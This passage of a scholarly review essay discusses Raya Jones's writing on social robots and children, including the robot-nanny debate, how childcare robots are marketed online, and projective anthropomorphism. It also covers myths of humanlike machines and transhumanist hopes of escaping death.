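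This reply is good if Meister is asking what a robot needs before people will play with it, but weak if he is asking what it needs to take part in its own right, as Jones's criterion requires. RUBI did not take part in that sense, so its success without scripts is not evidence about whether scripts would help a robot do so. Jones might answer that a robot can follow a script without having a point of view, but she would then have to explain what would give it one.

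In 2010, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argued that people could grant robots moral consideration within social relations, according to how a robot appears to them. In his view, it need not depend on the robot's inner properties, which people may be unable to verify. Jones cites him only in passing. The two address different questions, because a robot without a voice of its own might still deserve careful treatment.

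In a similar case at the San Diego preschool, some children cried when QRIO, a small Sony robot, fell over. The researchers advised the teachers to explain that it could not be damaged, but the teachers instead taught the children to be careful with it, so that they would not learn to push each other down. For Jones, the teachers were using the robot to help bring up the children. Coeckelbergh could treat the children's distress as part of a relationship that matters morally in itself. The problem with his view is that a manufacturer could win a robot more consideration by giving it bigger eyes. Jones's criterion avoids this problem because looking like a person does not give a robot a point of view.

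*Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020) would replace the question of whether robots can have emotions with whether they can coordinate emotionally with people. Researchers can study that by watching people and robots together. Jones's question is harder to study because she describes the dialogical space between people as unobservable. If so, it is unclear how anyone could tell that a robot had entered it. She does not insist that her criterion would work as a benchmark for engineers, and uses it mainly to show what their descriptions of robots leave out. It is well suited to that purpose, but it cannot settle a dispute about a particular machine.

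Jones also expressly sets aside the conditions under which a future AI might become a dialogical self, since discussing them would mean entering the debate about machine consciousness. Yet she writes in the same paper that engineers cannot translate dialogicality into algorithms, a claim that covers future machines as well as present ones. Not everyone would agree. In *Computational modelling of robot personhood and relationality*, a book reviewed in 2025, William Clocksin tries to model personhood and relationships between humans and robots computationally. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, expects new machines to combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities once thought to belong only to complex living things.

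The conversational AI of 2025 and 2026 makes the question more urgent. A chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation and argue against the user's opinion without a hidden operator supplying the words. Some users take it to be speaking for itself, so it can meet the half of Jones's definition of dialogicality that concerns recognition by others. People still disagree about whether it has a personal stance for them to recognise. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, suggests that a more basic question may be whether to think of a chatbot as a communication partner. A chatbot without a body falls outside Jones's definition of a social robot, but engineers can put the same software into a robot, and a RUBI that ran it could thank Greg without the researcher's help.

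## Robots for children and the imagining of humanlike machines, 2016–2023

Greg had two adults beside him when he played with RUBI, but by 2016 companies were selling robots that a child might use alone at home. Jones (2016), in *If it’s not broken, don’t fix it?*, found that opinion on the ethics of robots for children had split into two camps, neither of which had enough evidence for its position. Researchers were also studying children and robots in so many different ways that developmental psychologists could not easily use what roboticists had learned.

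Her main example was the "care-receiving robot", which a child looks after or teaches. Jones liked the idea, but the way researchers had tested it persuaded her that the field needed a broader framework, covering the robots, how children develop, what a society expects of a child who is developing well, and what decides which research gets done. For example, a trial might show that a four-year-old learns ten foreign words by teaching them to a robot, but not whether she could have learned as many by teaching her little brother, or why adults want her to learn them at four. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues, 2024) later examined how a child's developmental stage and individual characteristics affect interactions with robots, which is one part of what Jones asked for.

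### The robot-nanny debate

The two camps had already debated the issue in 2010, when the journal *Interaction Studies* published *The crying shame of robot nannies* by Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, along with replies from other researchers. The Sharkeys worried about small children spending much of their time in a robot's care. They did not object to robots as toys, in classrooms or in therapy.

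They reasoned that a childcare robot would sell only if it let parents stay away for longer than a television does, so manufacturers would try to make children bond with it. Children seemed willing to bond. In one study, preschoolers described a robot dog and a stuffed dog in much the same terms, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times. But secure attachment depends on a carer who responds sensitively to the child. Ten-month-old babies who reach an apparent drop in the floor look at their mother's face, and crawl on if she smiles. To guide a baby in this way, a robot would have to predict what the baby was about to do and assess whether it was sensible for that baby.

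The Sharkeys admitted they had "no direct experimental support as yet". Their evidence of serious harm came from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and from monkeys that scientists raised with cloth-covered dummies instead of mothers. The monkeys clung to the dummies for comfort but grew up rocking and clutching themselves. We can infer little from either case about a seven-year-old who spends two hours with a robot after school and the evening with his parents. The Sharkeys thought that occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television.

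Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with the Sharkeys on many points but thought they had exaggerated the threat. Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, argued from attachment research that children with part-time robot carers would probably still bond with humans, and that the quality of the human care would probably determine how the children turned out. Torras (2010), in *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, sided with the Sharkeys and wanted to use science fiction to bring the debate to the public. The Sharkeys replied in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, where they described their position as a middle ground. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how many hours a day parents would leave their children with robots, which nobody could know in 2010.

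In her 2015 book, Jones analysed the debate among these 29 writers, each an expert in either robotics or child development. She found that they differed in three independent ways: whether they leaned towards utopia or dystopia, whether they argued from facts or speculation, and whether they started from the technology or from psychology. A writer's starting point did not decide which side they took. For example, Petters and colleagues started from the same psychology of attachment as the Sharkeys but were much less worried.

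Jones's own contribution was to ask whether people who look after children need robots to help them, and what years of such help would do to both child and carer. She preferred the term "robot-assisted childcare" to "robot nanny", which keeps attention on the machine and on whether engineers can build it. A mother who works late may need an affordable after-school club, and a cleverer robot would not meet that need. However, Jones does not say how to establish a need. Parents also buy many things they do not need, such as televisions, and few people think they are wrong to do so for that reason alone.

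### Robots for children on the web

*Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare* (Jones, 2018) examines what a parent would find online about robot-assisted childcare. Jones uses "apperception" for the way people make sense of something new by fitting it into ideas they already have. She read and reread company websites, newspaper articles and blogs in 2016 and 2017. She does not say how many pages she read or how she chose them, so her remarks about what is common or scarce online are impressions, and other researchers could not repeat the study.

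The best-documented case is iPal, a child-sized humanoid that the company Avatar Mind launched in autumn 2016, mainly for China. The company's founder recommended it for the hours between school and the parents' return from work. The English website advertised the robot as "your child's best friend" and said parents could control it by phone and watch their child through it. The *Guardian* quoted Noel Sharkey's reaction, "This is awful", in its headline. By spring 2017 the company had reduced the "best friend" page to part of a fast-moving slide show. It also removed the remote-monitoring page from the English site, but the Chinese version stayed up until the autumn.

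Jones reads this as damage limitation in the countries where the criticism had appeared. The timing fits, but she also notes that Avatar Mind was adding other commercial uses for iPal, which would have been reason to rewrite the site anyway.

Jones noticed a wider change in how makers labelled their robots. In 2005 the Japanese company NEC had openly called its PaPeRo a childcare robot, but later makers sold "companions" and "home robots" with some of the same functions. The word "companion" suggests a playmate rather than a replacement for a parent, so makers can use it to avoid the controversy over childcare robots without resolving it.

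Jones thinks critics also did some harm by using the word "nanny". It makes people picture an android Mary Poppins, which they can easily dismiss as fantasy, and overlook the likelier danger of parents relying on remote monitoring. In January 2017 a company was advertising Aristotle, a plain speaker and camera that could soothe a waking baby, read stories aloud and answer a child's questions until she fell asleep. Such a device could take over the bedtime story without looking human. A British court had sentenced two parents to two years in prison for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions. The Sharkeys thought, however, that it would be hard to prove negligence against parents who had a robot watching the child and could be home within a couple of minutes.

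One article in Jones's collection, published in the *Japan Times* on 1 April 2016, was a hoax. It described a robotic system called RoHo, with a picture of a drone leading a cart of small children across a street. The article named the project's leader and location, but Jones searched online and found no independent confirmation that the project or its leader existed. Looking at the page more closely, she noticed the date and an April Fool's tag beside the text. Ten days later the newspaper reprinted the article for language learners, this time with a warning, to prompt a discussion of robots in childcare. In September 2017 it reported on a real project to monitor the breathing and heart rate of napping infants, and a hurried reader could not easily have told which of the two articles was the hoax.

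Jones's main conclusion is that such pages create an "illusion of expertise". Most came from companies and enthusiasts, and few from child psychologists. Readers may mistake enthusiasts' views for expert ones, especially when a page is full of exact details such as iPal's 25 motors. Robotics experts also made claims about children. Javier Movellan, who led the RUBI work, told *Wired* in 2010 that robots would help children become "stronger, smarter, happier, more sociable and more affective". According to Jones, his project had tested the robot's design but collected no data on what the children learned or how they were socialised. She adds that there was no evidence against his claim either.

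The study covers only half of this illusion, because Jones examined the pages but not their readers. A researcher could show parents such pages, ask them what proportion of child psychologists would recommend a companion robot, and compare their guesses with a survey of psychologists.

Some evidence suggested that both the hopes and the fears were too strong. Jones cites studies in which people who had bought a robot typically lost interest after less than ten hours of total use, and a robot that is no longer used can neither help nor harm a child. Those robots could say only a few things, however, and one that can hold an open-ended conversation may keep a child's attention for much longer.

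### *Engineering cheerful robots*

In *Engineering cheerful robots*, Jones (2018) moved from parents to the people who write ethical guidelines for robots. She considers such guidelines necessary and urgent, but asks whose values and whose idea of a good society they reflect. She also asks whether robots can pass on culture, citing reports that children pick up attitudes from robots they learn with, that parents feared the Amazon Echo was making their children rude, and that a head teacher hoped similar devices would help shy pupils to put up their hands. The head teacher's hope shows why the choice of values matters, because some families want a child to speak up while others prize reserve, and a guideline to build children's confidence would favour the first group.

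Jones had coined the term "technological imagination" in the 2015 book for seeing social issues in terms of what technology can do about them. In *Engineering Cheerful Robots* she uses a pair of arguments about two children to show how it can bias reasoning. Child A is autistic and has impaired social skills, which sessions with a robot raise to the average for A's age. Child B is not autistic and already has average skills. The first argument concludes that the robot will raise B's skills above the average. With invented numbers, if the robot raises A's score from 80 to 100, by this reasoning it should raise B's from 100 to 120.

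The second argument starts from the same facts but explains them. A has trouble with imitation and empathy because of a deficit in the mirror neuron system, and the robot helps because robots are less complex than people. B's skills come from an inborn interest in people and years of dealing with them. The robot is simpler than the people B already deals with, so it might hold back his development, just as spectacles that correct one child's sight will blur another's.

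The comparison clearly shows that a successful trial with autistic children is not evidence about anyone else. The second conclusion is less certain. Researchers dispute the mirror-neuron explanation of autism, and a simple partner might not harm B if he plays with his friends afterwards. Jones writes only that the robot "might be detrimental". Researchers could test this in a trial with children like B that also recorded how much time they spent with other people.

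The title comes from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who in 1959 used "cheerful robot" for a person who fits contentedly into a system and no longer wants to think or choose freely. Jones connects the phrase with technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. She had already quoted three computer scientists who wrote approvingly that "technology dictates the governance". If that were true, parents and governments could decide only how to adjust. Her own writing occasionally comes close to this view, as when she told general readers in the same year that the march of robots into people's lives "seems inevitable".

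### Robots in fiction and legend

That remark is from an article for The Conversation, which the World Economic Forum republished in March 2018 as *Lessons on robots from the book that inspired Blade Runner*. It marked fifty years since Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which only an empathy test can tell androids from people. Jones explains that scientists who speak of empathy in robots usually mean the ability to work out what someone believes or feels. Pepper, a robot that reads facial expressions and changes the colour of its eyes in response, has a little of this ability but does not feel sympathy. Jones adds that real robots seldom look like Dick's androids, because many designers prefer cartoonish shapes that children enjoy and adults don't find creepy.

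Dick's characters also care for artificial animals, and one buys artificial flies to feed a fake toad. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a later review, also covers people's empathy for robots and starts with the public's shock when somebody destroyed a robot called HitchBOT.

Jones's handbook chapter *Human-Robot Relationships* (2018) also draws on fiction, using Ray Bradbury's short story about a robot grandmother. The Sharkeys had opened their article with a line from *The Twilight Zone* about such a grandmother, as a warning. Jones is more hopeful, and suggests that if people understand that relationships make them who they are, they may adapt better to robots.

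In her 2017 paper on archaic man, Jones wrote that the earliest description of a humanlike machine she could find was in a Chinese book compiled around 350 BC. A craftsman shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings and keeps perfect time, but the king is furious when it flirts with the ladies of the court. To save his life, the craftsman takes the figure apart and shows that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. He then puts it back together, and the delighted king asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's.

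The historian Joseph Needham read this as a Taoist lesson that neither people nor the universe needs a conscious controller. The Jewish legend of the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi brings to life by magic, has nearly the opposite lesson. A golem has no soul, since only God can give one, and it brings disaster. In Ovid's story of Pygmalion, who falls in love with a statue he made, a goddess has to bring the statue to life.

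Jung required an archetypal image to recur with the same meaning, and these stories do not meet that test. The modern robot also has a known history. Karel Čapek introduced the word in his play *R.U.R.*, from a Czech term for the forced labour of serfs, and Isaac Asimov later imagined robots that ruled the world kindly. The word reached Japan without its association with serfdom, and puppets had a place in religious festivals there. Jones concludes that the robot is not an archetype in the strict sense of an image that arises without tradition. She leaves open a looser sense, because Jung also allowed for mixtures of tradition and spontaneous fantasy.

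Historical evidence could help explain where the image of a humanlike machine comes from. If storytellers passed it from one culture to another, it should appear along routes of trade and translation. If it arises spontaneously, it should also appear in societies that had no contact with the others. Finding it there would still not prove that people inherit the image, because children almost everywhere play with dolls, and anyone who has seen a doll can imagine one that moves.

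Jones is more convincing on how the old stories shape people's expectations. Ovid's statue has no name and no voice, and Pygmalion only imagines that it returns his kisses, yet two historians of robotics had presented Pygmalion as the high point of "empathic interaction" between humans and artificial creatures. In Jones's view, people who picture a future with robots tend to make a similar mistake by imagining that a machine replaces a friend or a spouse while the rest of their lives stays the same. The robot that one team built to generate love between humans and machines was a white furry dome on wheels, which Jones compares to a large tea cosy.

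### Projective anthropomorphism

In the 2022 paper Jones named this habit of expecting humanlike robots "projective anthropomorphism" and described it as an unconscious bias. She distinguishes it from two things roboticists already study. Designers give robots human features on purpose, and people react to a robot's looks or movements as if it were human. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, for instance, had to fight the instinct to treat the MIT robot Cog as a person when it made eye contact with her. Both involve a particular machine, whereas projective anthropomorphism occurs before anyone has met one. For example, news stories about automation often had pictures of humanoids, although a human shape is impractical for many workplace robots. This was true both in 2017, when headlines warned that robots would take people's jobs, and in 2018, when they promised that robots would create new ones.

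Psychologists use "projection" in several ways. Freud thought that a person who cannot admit to being jealous sees jealousy in others and so avoids seeing it in himself, while Jung thought that he has to see it in others before he can recognise it as his own. Jones's meaning is closest to a third use, in personality tests where someone draws a house, a tree and a person, and a psychologist looks for signs of how they experience the world. She suggests it is as if humanity had been asked to draw a human and had drawn a robot. The analogy gives the idea little support, because psychologists have long disputed whether such drawings reveal anything reliable about the people who make them. Jones says she is borrowing the general idea of these tests, not their method.

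Jones speculates that the bias arises because humans know themselves as separate beings who will die, and a double made of lasting material may express a wish to live on. People have been making figures in their own image for at least 35,000 years. Jones admits that nobody can know what the earliest figures meant to their makers, so the figures are evidence of the habit's age but not its cause.

She leaves the usefulness of the concept to future work, some of which would be easy to do. Researchers could tell people that a robot sorts parcels in a warehouse and ask them to draw it. If those who have seen the most robot films draw the most humanlike machines, familiarity may be enough to explain the bias. If fear of death is behind it, people just reminded of death should draw more humanlike robots than people who have been thinking about something else. Without such a result, a journalist's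 choice of picture is equally good evidence of a lazy convention and of an unconscious need.

### Scientism and transhumanism

*Seeking Reason and Rebirth* (2023) returns to the wish to escape death. Jones discusses transhumanists, who want technology to free people from the limits of their bodies. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, predicted in 2005 that "our mortality will be in our own hands". Jones asks whether the ambition to live forever is archetypal.

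Jones first examines what she calls scientism, a faith in science's power to explain and improve human life. She sees it in Jungians who try to rescue archetypes with biology. Jung regarded groups of three as an archetype in the history of religion. Fairy-tale characters also get three wishes, and three is a lucky number in Japan. Jones asks what survival advantage anyone could have gained from imagining that three is lucky. She compares these attempts to rescue archetypes to an adventure story in which something is wrong with Jung's theory and the hero saves it after a hard journey through the sciences.

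Other Jungians study "cultural complexes", unconscious patterns that are supposed to drive whole groups. They tend to treat Jung's theory as needing no further proof. In one article, researchers described their own feelings and dreams about their dissertation topics, which included human trafficking in India, to help explain oppression. Jones does not see how a researcher's dreams could explain what happens in a society.

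Jung sorted stories of rebirth into five kinds: the transmigration of souls, reincarnation, resurrection, renewal within a single lifetime, and taking part in a ritual of transformation. A person who outlived their body by copying their mind into a computer would fit the category of renewal within a lifetime. Jones nevertheless refuses to explain transhumanism by a rebirth archetype, partly because that would distract from conscious motives such as the technology industry's financial interests. Erik Goodwyn pictured all possible stories on a landscape where some places act like gravity wells, drawing stories in because they match something in the human mind. Jones borrows this image but reverses cause and effect, so that a well exists because many separate stories have gathered in one place. Her version avoids assuming an archetype in order to prove one, but it does not explain why the stories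 gather there.

She also sees an important difference between the old stories of religious rebirth, which is meant to make someone a better person, and the hopes of transhumanists, who would discard the body and keep the self as it was. Living longer, Jones writes, "will not make us more virtuous or enlightened". She expects the gap between rich and poor to widen if only some people can afford the enhancements. But she does not dismiss the predictions for sounding like myths. In the twelfth century the philosopher Maimonides gave an iron ship floating in the air as an example of an impossible thing, and people now take aeroplanes for granted.

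Jones accepts that nobody can tell from a text alone what it does for the people who believe it. Interviews with transhumanists would be better evidence, particularly if they showed whether an interest in living forever goes with fear of death, loss of religious faith or a stake in a technology company. The category "renewal within a single lifetime" also needs testing, because it is so broad that it might include a gym advertisement. The test would be whether readers who do not know the theory find the theme more often in transhumanist writing than in other writing about health and the future.
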